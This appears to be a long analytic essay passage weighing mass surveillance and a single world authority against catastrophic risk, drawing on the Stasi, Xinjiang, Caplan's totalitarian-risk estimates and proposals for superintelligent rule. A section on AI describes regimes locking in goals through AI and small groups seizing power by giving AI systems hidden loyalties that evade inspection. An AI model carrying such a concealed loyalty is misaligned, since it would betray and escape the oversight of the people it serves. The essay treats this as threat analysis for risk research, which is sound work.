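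### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and about 189,000 informers, in a country of 16.4 million people. It employed one officer for every 180 inhabitants, compared with about one for every 600 in the Soviet Union. Counting informers, one person in 59 worked for the Stasi.

On 1 June 1989 the Stasi told East Germany's leaders that there were about 160 opposition groups, with some 2,500 active members and a hard core of about 60. On 31 August its minister, Erich Mielke, asked his senior officers whether an uprising like the one of June 1953 might break out the next day. An officer from the district of Gera assured him that it would not, because the Stasi was there to prevent one. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and in January 1990 protesters occupied the Stasi's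 headquarters.

The Stasi knew the dissidents well but failed to foresee how many ordinary people would join them. *Now Out of Never* (1991), by the economist Timur Kuran, argues that such surprises happen because people who fear the authorities hide what they think, so neither the government nor their neighbours can tell how many would protest if it became safer. On this account, heavy surveillance gives a government some information but makes people's real opinions harder to learn.

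The Stasi might have handled three people secretly building a weapon better than it handled the crowd of 70,000 in Leipzig. The crowd did not need to hide, and the police could see it. The regime fell largely because the Soviet Union would not send troops and the East German leaders did not order a massacre, so its fall does not show that the Stasi could not have caught a small group of bomb-makers.

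The Stasi sometimes helped or protected terrorists it knew about. In 1982 it confiscated explosives from an associate of Carlos the Jackal. The next year a Stasi officer, Helmut Voigt, returned them, and Carlos's group used them to bomb the French cultural centre in West Berlin, killing one man and injuring more than 20 other people. In 1994 a Berlin court convicted Voigt of assisting the attack. The Stasi also gave new identities to ten former members of the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group. It protected these people partly because their targets were in the West. A world authority would have no foreign rival to harm this way, but its security service might still protect violent people who were useful at home.

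### Xinjiang

Xinjiang is a region of north-western China whose largest ethnic group, the Uyghurs, is mostly Muslim. The police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits. It sends officers the names of people to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' mobile app and had a security company reverse-engineer it.

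The app treated mostly lawful behaviour as suspicious. It directed officers' attention to people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, often avoided using their front door or had little to do with their neighbours. It also flagged 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and many of the private networks that people use to get around censorship.

Another leak shows what could happen to the people the system flagged. In the *China Cables* (2019), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published an internal bulletin covering one week of June 2017 in southern Xinjiang. The platform had produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, about 22 times as many as the 706 they placed in criminal detention.

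Police in the regional capital, Urumqi, also searched phones for files on a list of about 50,000 items that they considered violent or extremist. Human Rights Watch found in *China: Phone Search Program Tyrannizes Uyghurs* (2023) that police searched 1.2 million phones about 11 million times in nine months and found matches on about 1,400, or roughly one in 860. More than half of the matching files that Human Rights Watch examined were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

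The Chinese government says the campaign works. In its 2019 white paper, *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang*, it claimed that since 2014 the authorities had broken up 1,588 violent gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. It also said the region had seen no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016.

The earlier danger was real. In May 2014, attackers drove into a market in Urumqi and threw explosives, killing 39 people. Attacks may plausibly have stopped or nearly stopped since, although independent journalists can't work freely enough in Xinjiang to confirm it. But the surveillance came with checkpoints, confiscated passports and the detention of perhaps a million people, and any of these could have reduced violence. A government that locks up much of a population will probably catch some would-be attackers, even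 if it picks people almost at random. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

The government's figures do not show how many of those 12,995 people had planned to hurt anyone, which is what matters for Bostrom's proposal. The same white paper reports more than 30,000 people punished for "illegal religious activities", so the campaign plainly targeted much more than violence.

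### Effects on people nobody accused

The harm surveillance does to ordinary people is easier to measure than its success against plots. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch used the Stasi's records in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). On average, about 0.4 per cent of a county's population were informers, but some counties had more than twice that share, partly because some of the Stasi's district offices recruited more heavily than others. The economists therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, because these were otherwise fairly similar.

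Years after reunification, people in counties that once had more informers trusted strangers and public institutions less. They also earned less, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to run their own businesses. Neighbouring districts may have differed in other ways that the study could not capture, though the central government in Berlin set most economic policy. If the result is right, a surveillance system can keep doing harm for decades after it is abolished. The result also counts against Bostrom's suggestion that surveillance might build trust between strangers, although informers, who might be one's friends, could damage trust more than cameras do.

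The law scholar Jonathon Penney studied a milder effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that might attract official attention, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, views fell by about 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the method of comparison, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Several groups of less sensitive articles showed no comparable fall. Some of the decline may have come from fading interest after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. Still, the study suggests that just knowing about surveillance can deter people from reading lawful material.

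For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three colleagues studied whether surveillance reduces protest, using almost 3 million Chinese government contracts and records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, the economists used the fact that people protest more in good weather. Good weather increased protests less in places that had bought more of the technology. However, the records of unrest came from news reports, and officials who buy cameras may also be better at silencing journalists.

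The evidence that cameras stop violence is weaker. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), a review of 40 years of research by Eric Piza and colleagues, found that cameras reduced crime by about 13 per cent, most clearly in car parks, but found no significant effect on violent crime. Most of those cameras were far simpler than Bostrom's tags, and many had nobody watching them.

### What AI has changed

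The Stasi needed people to follow suspects, open letters and listen to tapes. Watching 8 billion people at the Stasi's staffing ratio would take about 44 million full-time staff and another 92 million informers. Software can now transcribe speech, read messages and match faces at a small fraction of the former cost. More than two dozen advocacy groups warned in a letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, that AI was making it easier than ever for the American government to analyse people's habits, associations and beliefs.

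Accuracy has improved most in recognising people. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best software failed to find the right face in about 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. London's Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that its live cameras had scanned more than 3 million faces in a year, produced ten false alerts and helped officers make 962 arrests. At that rate of error, scanning everyone in the world once a day would produce about 27,000 false alerts a day, compared with 8 million in the earlier example.

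These cameras had an easier task than finding an unknown plotter, though. The police gave the software a list of wanted people, which would not include a plotter with no record. The figures also leave out anyone on the list whom the cameras missed. Software meant to predict crime has done much worse. The Markup, an American news site, checked 23,631 predictions one company made for the police of Plainfield, New Jersey (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, 2023). Fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime, and those were mostly common offences such as robbery and burglary. There is plenty of data on such offences, but almost none on people who try to destroy civilization.

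AI has therefore been more useful so far to governments that know whom they want to watch. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The proposal suggests what some officials would like to do with the technology, though it doesn't show that the system was built.

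### Why success is so hard to measure

Catastrophic plots are rare, so a useless system can go a long time without a failure. If someone attempts one every 20 years on average, the chance of no attempt in seven years, about the period the board examined, is e^(−7/20), or roughly 70 per cent. With no attempts, a system that would catch every plot would have the same record as one that would catch none.

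Governments may also keep their successes secret to avoid revealing their methods. This is a reasonable defence in general but a weak one for the American telephone programme, because the board saw classified material and the agencies had every reason to show it their best cases. Historians have also had access to the Stasi's surviving files since the early 1990s. Secrecy is a much larger obstacle in Xinjiang, where it hides wrongful detentions as well as foiled attacks.

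Deterrence leaves no record, because nobody can count the people who abandoned an attack for fear of being seen. It may explain some of the quiet in Xinjiang. It would help less against Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The Stasi and the Xinjiang police spent much of their effort on dissent and religion, so we can learn little from their records about how well the same staff and machines would have done if they had looked only for weapons. A more focused system might catch more plotters and harm fewer people, but none of these cases involved one.

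### Acts that nearly everyone condemns

Bostrom argues only that governments should be able to prevent acts "very strongly disapproved of by a very large supermajority", but that condition would not stop a government from using the same ability against other acts. It could use cameras installed to detect bomb-making to identify people who pray. Limits on such use would have to come from laws and from people with the power to enforce them.

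The American case gives some reason to think this is possible. Improper FBI searches seem to have fallen after judges, inspectors and Congress put pressure on the bureau, which needed Congress to renew the programme. But the public learned of the telephone records only because a contractor broke the law, and the board that reviewed them had not functioned from 2008 to 2012 because it had no members.

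The wording of the condition is also easy to satisfy. Nearly everyone condemns terrorism, so officials can suppress other things by calling them terrorism or extremism, as officials in Xinjiang did with ordinary religious practice. A strict legal definition would help, provided the people who apply it are independent of those who run the surveillance.

A supermajority requirement offers minorities little protection, even if officials are honest. China's roughly 12 million Uyghurs are less than 1 per cent of its population. If they all valued a custom that everyone else in the country strongly disapproved of, more than 99 per cent of people would condemn it, the level of disapproval Bostrom uses to define the limits of today's policing. In a world state, a group of that size would be about 0.15 per cent of the population. A rule could require each group's consent, but then a single group could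 block surveillance that everyone else considered necessary for survival.

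## Caplan's permanent world dictatorship: does one authority replace one catastrophe with another?

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), that people who unite the world to prevent a catastrophe might cause a worse one, because a world government that became totalitarian could last for a very long time. Its subjects would have no foreign country to compare with their own and nowhere to defect to.

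### How totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan defines a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake how people live and think, using an official ideology, a single party, a secret police and control of the economy and the media. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the 20th century. He cites estimates that Maoist China caused about 65 million deaths, Nazi Germany 25 million and the Soviet Union 20 million.

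But the worst periods were short. The Nazis ruled for 12 years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. If such regimes always soften within a lifetime or so, a world version would be terrible but temporary. Caplan thinks the worst periods were short largely because of luck.

Germany is Caplan's clearest case. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. His generals had wanted a less aggressive policy, so nothing inside Germany forced him to take on so many enemies.

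Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors made the changes. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised loyal communists everywhere. His successors stopped the public discussion but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 few reliable veterans of the Stalin years remained, and the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping allowed private farming soon after Mao's death.

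Caplan argues that economic failure doesn't explain why these systems ended, since they were most secure when they performed worst. Mao stayed in power even though his Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people. The reforms came when life was comparatively good, from leaders who were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth.

Caplan thinks they lost faith mainly because they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Senior officials saw this first, since they were the ones who travelled. A regime could cut itself off, as Albania did, but then it would stop learning from other countries and eventually become weak enough for those countries to overthrow it. A totalitarian government therefore had to choose between exposing its future leaders to foreign influence and falling behind.

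The evidence for this is thin. Caplan himself says that the collapse of the Soviet bloc amounts to about one observation. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through two successions from father to son, even though neighbouring South Korea is far richer and shares its language. Khrushchev's colleagues also had a domestic reason to end the terror, since Stalin had killed a great many senior officials and might well have killed them too. A world dictator's officials would have the same interest in their own safety.

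So a world dictatorship might also soften, but it would still not be free. Caplan notes in a footnote that authoritarian governments, which demand obedience but don't try to remake people, have lasted much longer than totalitarian ones. His estimates leave out an authoritarian world government, which may be more likely than a totalitarian one and just as hard to remove.

### Why a world dictatorship might last

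With no outside world, officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible. The government could stop inventing things without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime".

Bostrom gives a longer list of lost protections in *What is a Singleton?* If one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system today, others may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people can leave. Foreign science eventually reaches those who stay, and more successful countries serve as models for reform or revolution. The subjects of a bad singleton would have none of these protections. He thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent all internal challenges.

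Caplan gives surveillance a small part in making a world dictatorship permanent. After Stalin, he points out, the Soviet government kept a whole country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from secret doubters in the party, whom cameras do little to expose. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could exclude doubters from power, drugs that make people docile, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive. In a 2005 Econlib post, he wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

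If Caplan is right, Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would not make a tyranny permanent by itself. But a regime could use its cameras to stop ordinary people from organising and also use tests to keep reformers from rising to power.

Herb Kahler, a reader of the same Econlib post, suggested that a world state might be safer than a national one in one way: dictators use foreign enemies to justify emergency powers, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Orwell made a similar point in *1984*, where three hostile superstates keep their populations loyal by fighting one another. But an authority that exists to stop small groups would still have an enemy, because it could always claim that a plotter was hiding somewhere and the public could not check.

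Tyranny might also weaken the protection that led people to accept it. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan attributes such failures partly to concentrated power and partly to fear, because people who warn of disaster in a totalitarian state sound disloyal. He adds that these regimes can be very effective once they take a goal seriously, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. A world dictator might therefore pursue plotters vigorously but never be told about a leak from his own laboratory.

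### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last a thousand years or more, at 5 per cent. He also gives the chance under various conditions:

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1 per cent |
| The number falls to one | 25 per cent |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control it | 3 per cent |
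| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10 per cent |

Caplan calls these figures guesses and gives them because numbers make disagreements clearer. In a later Econlib post (2008), he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

Caplan does not say how likely he thinks a world government is, but his figures imply a chance of about 20 per cent. A world government leaves only one country, so almost all of the 5 per cent must come from futures with one, and he gives those futures a 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. His overall figure is low mostly because he doubts that the world will unite, so people who propose to unite it can take little comfort from that figure.

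The 25 per cent covers every way the number of countries might fall to one, including conquest, so it is also not quite the risk of founding a democratic world government. A careful federation might be less risky than the average. Caplan would probably say the difference is small, because he expects any world government to begin democratically and thinks the danger comes afterwards.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives a separate rough estimate of below 1 per cent over about the next century. That is close to Caplan's 5 per cent over a thousand years, which comes to about 0.5 per cent a century if spread evenly. But the 80,000 Hours estimate also covers a dictator who permanently controls only one great power. It is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, and a world government would leave no one outside it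 to do so.

### Could a democratic world government stay democratic?

The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a broader case against world government in an essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. He favours free trade and nearly open borders, and is not a nationalist. He opposes world government largely because he values migration, since people who can leave a country have some protection against its rulers.

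People also have more influence over the laws they live under by moving abroad than by voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy, while migrants have good reason to study their destination. A world electorate would have even more to learn. Somin asks how well American voters would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese, and vice versa. He concedes that a world government might open borders between its regions, but notes that many governments restrict movement within their own countries.

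Somin's greatest fear is that a democratic world government would turn into a dictatorship. He says that even a 1 per cent chance of this each year would mean a 37 per cent chance over a century, but 37 per cent is the chance that democracy survives (0.99^100). The chance of dictatorship is about 63 per cent, so his argument is stronger than he realised.

This is much more pessimistic than Caplan's estimate. A 25 per cent chance over a thousand years is about one in 3,500 a year, or roughly 3 per cent over the first century. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because most dictatorships are not totalitarian and do not last a thousand years. Somin himself guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world government is "far less than 50 percent". Neither man has data on world governments, and national democracies are an uncertain guide. Somin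 thinks a world democracy would be more fragile than rich national democracies, because many of its people would have little experience of democratic government.

Caplan also thinks the world can manage without a world government. A few large powers emit most of the greenhouse gases, so an agreement among them would achieve a great deal even if every other country refused to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 greatly reduced ozone-damaging pollution, and it didn't require a world government.

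These examples do not apply well to the threat from small groups. The harm from emissions depends on their total, so an agreement that covers 80 per cent of them achieves most of the benefit, but a pandemic could start in a single country that refuses to police its laboratories. Somin's argument that a world government would be dangerous is therefore more convincing than his argument that the world could easily do without one.

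### Weighing one risk against the other

The choice can be put as an inequality. Creating a singleton lowers the expected loss only if

(fall in the chance of other catastrophes) × (their loss) > (rise in the chance of permanent tyranny) × (its loss)

Caplan puts the chance of lasting tyranny at 0.1 per cent if the world keeps its present number of countries and 25 per cent if it unites, a difference of 24.9 percentage points. If a thousand years of tyranny is exactly as bad as a devastation from which civilization recovers, a single world authority must lower the chance of such a devastation over those thousand years by more than 24.9 points to do more good than harm.

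If the tyranny is ten times as bad, the required fall is 249 points, which is impossible for a single probability. But a civilization that recovers can suffer devastation again, so it makes more sense to count how many devastations the authority would prevent on average:

| Loss from tyranny, compared with one devastation | Devastations to prevent in 1,000 years | One every |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 4,000 years |
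| 10 times | 2.5 | 400 years |
| 100 times | 25 | 40 years |
| 1,000 times | 250 | 4 years |

If the authority prevented only half of all devastations, the rate of attempts needed to justify it would double. In the second row, for example, there would have to be one devastation every 200 years without the authority.

Ten times looks like a modest figure for how much worse the tyranny would be than a devastation. A devastation at Bostrom's threshold kills 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people. If each loses 40 years of life, the total is 48 billion years. A tyranny over 8 billion people for a thousand years affects 8 trillion years of life, about 167 times as many, so it would be ten times as bad if it made each year only 6 per cent worse. If it made each year 30 per cent worse, it would be 50 times as bad, and the authority would have to prevent a devastation about every 80 years.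 This estimate understates the devastation because it ignores the suffering of survivors and the economic collapse, but it may also understate the tyranny, since Caplan's regime might last much longer than a thousand years.

The comparison changes if the other catastrophe is extinction, because extinction is permanent too. Caplan writes that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and 80,000 Hours describes it as equally bad or worse. If the two are equally bad, an authority that always prevented extinction would be worth having as long as the risk of extinction without it was more than about one in 3,500 a year.

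The assumptions that matter most are therefore how often devastation would happen without the authority and whether the damage is permanent. Under Sotos's equation, 180,000 capable people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing devastation in a year, would cause it about once every five or six years, which is often enough for every row of the table except the last. But small groups have never caused such devastation, and no known weapon would let them do so easily. Caplan's 25 per cent could be much too high, but it can't be too low by more than a factor of four, because no probability exceeds 100 per cent. There is no such limit on how much worse a permanent loss could be than a temporary one.

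Someone should probably accept the authority, even at a considerable risk of tyranny, if they think a Type-1 technology is about to appear, but not if they think one is only possible. Caplan concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he objects that people have often believed this and been wrong. For example, governments that waged "total war" on poverty often caused famines, while many countries that did little about it grew rich.

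### Counting the wars it would prevent

A singleton would also prevent wars between states, a benefit the inequality so far leaves out. The two world wars killed very roughly 4 per cent of the people then alive. Wars in ten centuries like the 20th would kill the equivalent of 40 per cent of a world population, or about 2.7 devastations at Bostrom's threshold. Preventing those deaths would be just enough to justify the singleton in the second row of the table, even if it stopped no terrorists, but not nearly enough if the tyranny were 50 times as bad.

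A nuclear war could be worse than either world war. If its chance were one in 1,000 a year, that alone would add one expected devastation over 1,000 years. Caplan wrote in a 2008 Econlib post that nuclear war was the only danger in the volume that gave him pause. It also seems to be the danger a world government could best prevent, but he gives it little weight in his chapter.

These benefits are uncertain as well. The great powers have not fought a general war since 1945, so the 20th century may be a poor guide. A world state could also have civil wars. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in mid-19th-century China, killed at least 20 million people, more than 1 per cent of humanity. An attempt to unite the world by force could also start the kind of war that unification is meant to prevent.

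Some of the deaths are hard to assign to one side of the inequality. 80,000 Hours estimates that the worst crimes of totalitarian regimes killed about as many people as both world wars together, and adds that the Second World War could itself be counted among those crimes. If tyrannies start many of the worst wars, then fewer tyrannies would mean fewer wars, with or without a world government.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

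Caplan's technologies all address the same weakness of dictatorship: the dictator eventually dies and has to trust his successor. Advanced AI might remove this weakness more directly. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical dictator who gives an AI system control of the army and the surveillance network and instructs it to keep pursuing his goals after his death.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined whether this could work. A regime or set of values is locked in when nobody, inside or outside, can change it any longer. They concluded that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They did not argue that anyone was likely to do this or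 that the goals would have to be bad.

Their argument depends on a difference between human and digital minds. The people who interpret a constitution die, and each generation interprets it afresh. An institution run by AI could store complete copies of the minds that understood its founders' intentions and consult them in any dispute. It could also keep many copies of everything and regularly compare them.

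Comparing copies is an effective way to correct random errors. Suppose a system keeps five copies of an instruction, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and restores whatever the majority contains. If the errors are independent, the chance that most copies are wrong in a given year is about one in 100,000. With 15 copies, it is less than one in a trillion. Adding copies takes few resources, so random decay would hardly limit how long the instructions could last.

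The errors might not be independent, however. A flaw in the design would affect every copy, and so would a deliberate change by someone with access to all of them. If engineers had misunderstood what the founder wanted, copying would preserve the mistake and the system would enforce it. The regime would also have to be strong enough to defeat every internal or external challenge, which is much easier if it already rules the world.

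### Seizing power with few followers

A ruler also needs people to carry out orders. In August 1991 the plotters against Gorbachev commanded the army, the police and the KGB, but elite units would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* starts from the observation that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants. If machines could do that work, people's refusal to obey would matter far less.

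Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways a small group could seize power once AI is better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. A leader could replace officials who are loyal to an institution with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that inspectors would struggle to detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI companies. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, warns that established democracies would also be at risk.

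These would be small groups, attacking from inside the institutions meant to stop such groups. A world authority with AI police would be an unusually valuable target because whoever captured it would face no rival of comparable strength, unlike someone who captured a national government and still had to face other countries.

To reduce the risk, Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want several parties to have access to the best systems. A world authority could adopt all of these measures, but its suppliers and auditors would hardly be independent if it appointed them all.

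### Would an early authority prevent a worse one?

The best reply to Caplan from supporters of a world authority also concerns AI. His figures assume that tyranny is very unlikely if the world stays divided. In correspondence that Caplan reports in a footnote, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. A country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate everyone else, and an existing authority could stop it. Caplan answered that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

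The comparison depends heavily on whether he was right. Suppose that AI raises the chance of lasting tyranny in a divided world from 0.1 to 15 per cent, and that the chance under a world government stays at 25 per cent. Uniting the world would then add 10 percentage points of risk instead of 24.9. If tyranny is ten times as bad as a devastation, the authority would have to prevent one devastation in a thousand years to be worth creating, instead of two and a half. If a well-designed authority had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, creating it would reduce the risks of both tyranny and devastation. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, and AI might also raise the risk of tyranny under a world government above 25 per cent.

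The philosopher William MacAskill takes the danger of a breakthrough more seriously than Caplan did. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he argues that if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, whoever controls them might gradually become something like a world government without anyone voting for it. He would prefer several countries to develop such AI together, or one country to do so with power shared among many parties. But he warns that any single project increases the risk of autocracy. A world authority set up early would have to limit this risk from the start, and so would a surveillance system that a government builds in calm times and leaves switched off.

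As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it. This might restore some of the pressure that Caplan thinks brought reform to Moscow and Beijing. If some regions were freer and richer than others, future rulers would see the difference, and people could move between them. All regions would have to accept the same controls on dangerous laboratories, but they could differ in most other ways.

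But the diversity would last only as long as the central government allowed it. Somin observes in his Cato Institute essay that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power despite federal constitutions, especially during crises. Regions without armies could not defeat the central government in war, as other countries defeated Nazi Germany.

### A mandate that expires

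As another safeguard, Forethought proposes making new global institutions explicitly temporary, so that they end unless their members approve them again. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because each generation had a right to make its own. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

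A short mandate would lower the risk considerably if it really ended. At the rate implied by Caplan's 25 per cent, a world government that lasted 20 years would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of turning into a lasting tyranny. At Somin's 1 per cent a year, the chance of some kind of dictatorship would be about 18 per cent.

Intelsat could not have refused to negotiate, because its members had armies and it did not. A singleton, by definition, can defeat any threat to its supremacy. If the member states could refuse to renew its mandate and force it to comply, they would hold the highest power themselves, and the authority would be a singleton only in the sense that the states acted as one. Otherwise, its mandate would expire on schedule only if its rulers chose to give up power.

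The danger might also outlast a temporary mandate. Once people know how to build a weapon like "easy nukes", they will still know it in 20 years, and a plotter could wait for the controls to lapse. Temporary mandates suit threats that a defence may eventually remove, such as a pathogen for which researchers expect to develop a vaccine. For a permanent threat, members would have to keep renewing the authority, and each renewal would give it more time to become entrenched.

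### Leaving for another planet

In theory, an independent colony in space could take in refugees, keep banned books and show people on Earth another way to live. It might restore several of the protections that Bostrom lists, at least for those who could afford the journey.

The colony might be no freer than Earth. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has pointed out that people who need a machine to make their air are easy to control. Settlers who depended on supplies from Earth would also have to obey whoever launched the ships.

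Distance makes it hard to govern people who do not want to be governed. A radio signal takes about three minutes to reach Mars when the planets are closest and about 22 when they are furthest apart, so an officer on Earth who asked about something suspicious would wait six to 45 minutes for an answer. Local officers could respond faster, but someone would have to watch them too, and if they rebelled, reinforcements from Earth would take several months to arrive.

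No government could police a colony around another star from Earth. Proxima Centauri, the nearest, is about 4.2 light years away, so a question and its answer would take eight and a half years. If a colony there rebelled and Earth sent ships as soon as the news arrived, at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft has flown, they would get there about 47 years after the rebellion began. The government could only send police along with the colonists, perhaps machines with fixed instructions, and hope that they stayed loyal.

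Settling space protects the colonists from Earth, but they may become a threat to it. In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), the philosopher Torres argues that settlers on distant worlds would develop into very different civilizations, and perhaps different species, with powerful weapons and little reason to trust one another. They would be too far apart for a common authority to keep the peace, and each side might strike first out of fear. Torres concludes that humanity should delay colonising space, perhaps indefinitely.

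The political scientist Daniel Deudney reaches a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020). Technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also be used as a weapon, by steering them towards it. He also warns that expansion into space could help one power dominate everyone on Earth by giving it military control of the planet's orbits. Forethought describes an economic version of this danger. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. Settling space could therefore help create a singleton as well as offer an escape from one.

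Distance gives Earth some protection against small groups on Mars. A ship takes months to arrive, which allows time for inspection and quarantine, and releasing a pathogen in Tokyo would be much harder from Mars than from Japan. But at Bostrom's rate of one person in a million, a settlement of a million people would still contain one would-be attacker on average. An authority that wanted complete protection would have to police the settlement or prevent anything dangerous from leaving it. If it could do either reliably, it could probably also stop refugees from arriving there.

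## Rule by a superintelligence, and whether people under it would be free

Caplan fears human rulers who might abuse their power. The philosopher Torres has proposed that a friendly superintelligence govern the world instead, under a new social contract, an arrangement Torres calls a "supersingleton". The superintelligence might police small groups better than any human government could and have no wish to mistreat anyone. But people could hardly check or remove it, and on one important account of freedom that would make them unfree however well it treated them.

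### Torres's argument

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that new technologies are giving people outside governments unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars therefore want states to become a little "less liberal" and watch their citizens on a large scale. But the same technologies are weakening the state's ability to enforce the law, so it may be unable to do this policing. Torres concludes that, as things look now, the only plausible solution is a supersingleton, a single world authority run by a superintelligence. That would be another reason to solve the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI smarter than humans benefits them.

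The philosopher Huemer (2020) explains why useful inventions so often have destructive uses. A jet airliner needs a great deal of stored energy to carry people a long way, and hijackers can direct that energy at a building. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu say that harming people is easier than benefiting them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they claim that humans already have the means to wipe out life on Earth.

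In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (Nautilus, 2019), Torres describes the trend as a fall in the ratio of killers to killed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines three people who program 10 million tiny drones, each carrying a gram or two of explosive, and send them to New York in three lorries. If a tenth of the drones found a target, three people would kill a million. Torres adds that states justify their existence by protecting people from one another, and asks what would justify them if anyone anywhere could attack anyone else.

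### How well the argument holds up

Nobody has carried out an attack like the one Russell describes. Russia and Ukraine have used drones in very large numbers since 2022, but they have had the support of factories and armies, and each drone has usually had its own pilot. Software may remove the need for pilots. Even so, it would take a great many such attacks to cause devastation by Bostrom's standard, so Torres's argument depends on a weapon worse than drones, such as an engineered pathogen. Torres admits that new technologies may empower people less than expected, that defence may stay ahead of attack, and that climate change may bring civilization down first.

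The proposal for less liberal states comes mainly from Persson and Savulescu. According to Sotala's *Book review* (2012), their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) argues that human morality evolved for life in small groups. People readily make sacrifices for those they know, but weapons of mass destruction and climate change require sacrifices for strangers. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* reports that Persson and Savulescu fear liberal democracy may fail to meet such threats.

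In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu deny that anyone has a moral right to stop others from learning things about them, and they see no deep moral objection to surveillance. A state may still create a legal right to privacy where it does some good. For example, it can ban stalking because a man who follows a stranger for weeks probably plans something she would not agree to. But this reasoning also counts against their proposal, because citizens could fairly suspect the plans of a state that followed them all their lives.

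Besides surveillance, they want "moral enhancement", which might use drugs or genetic changes to strengthen people's sympathy and sense of justice. They wrote in 2008 that it should be compulsory if it were safe. Torres's argument by elimination works only if moral enhancement is also insufficient. It probably is, because making people less murderous on average does little when a single attacker can cause a catastrophe.

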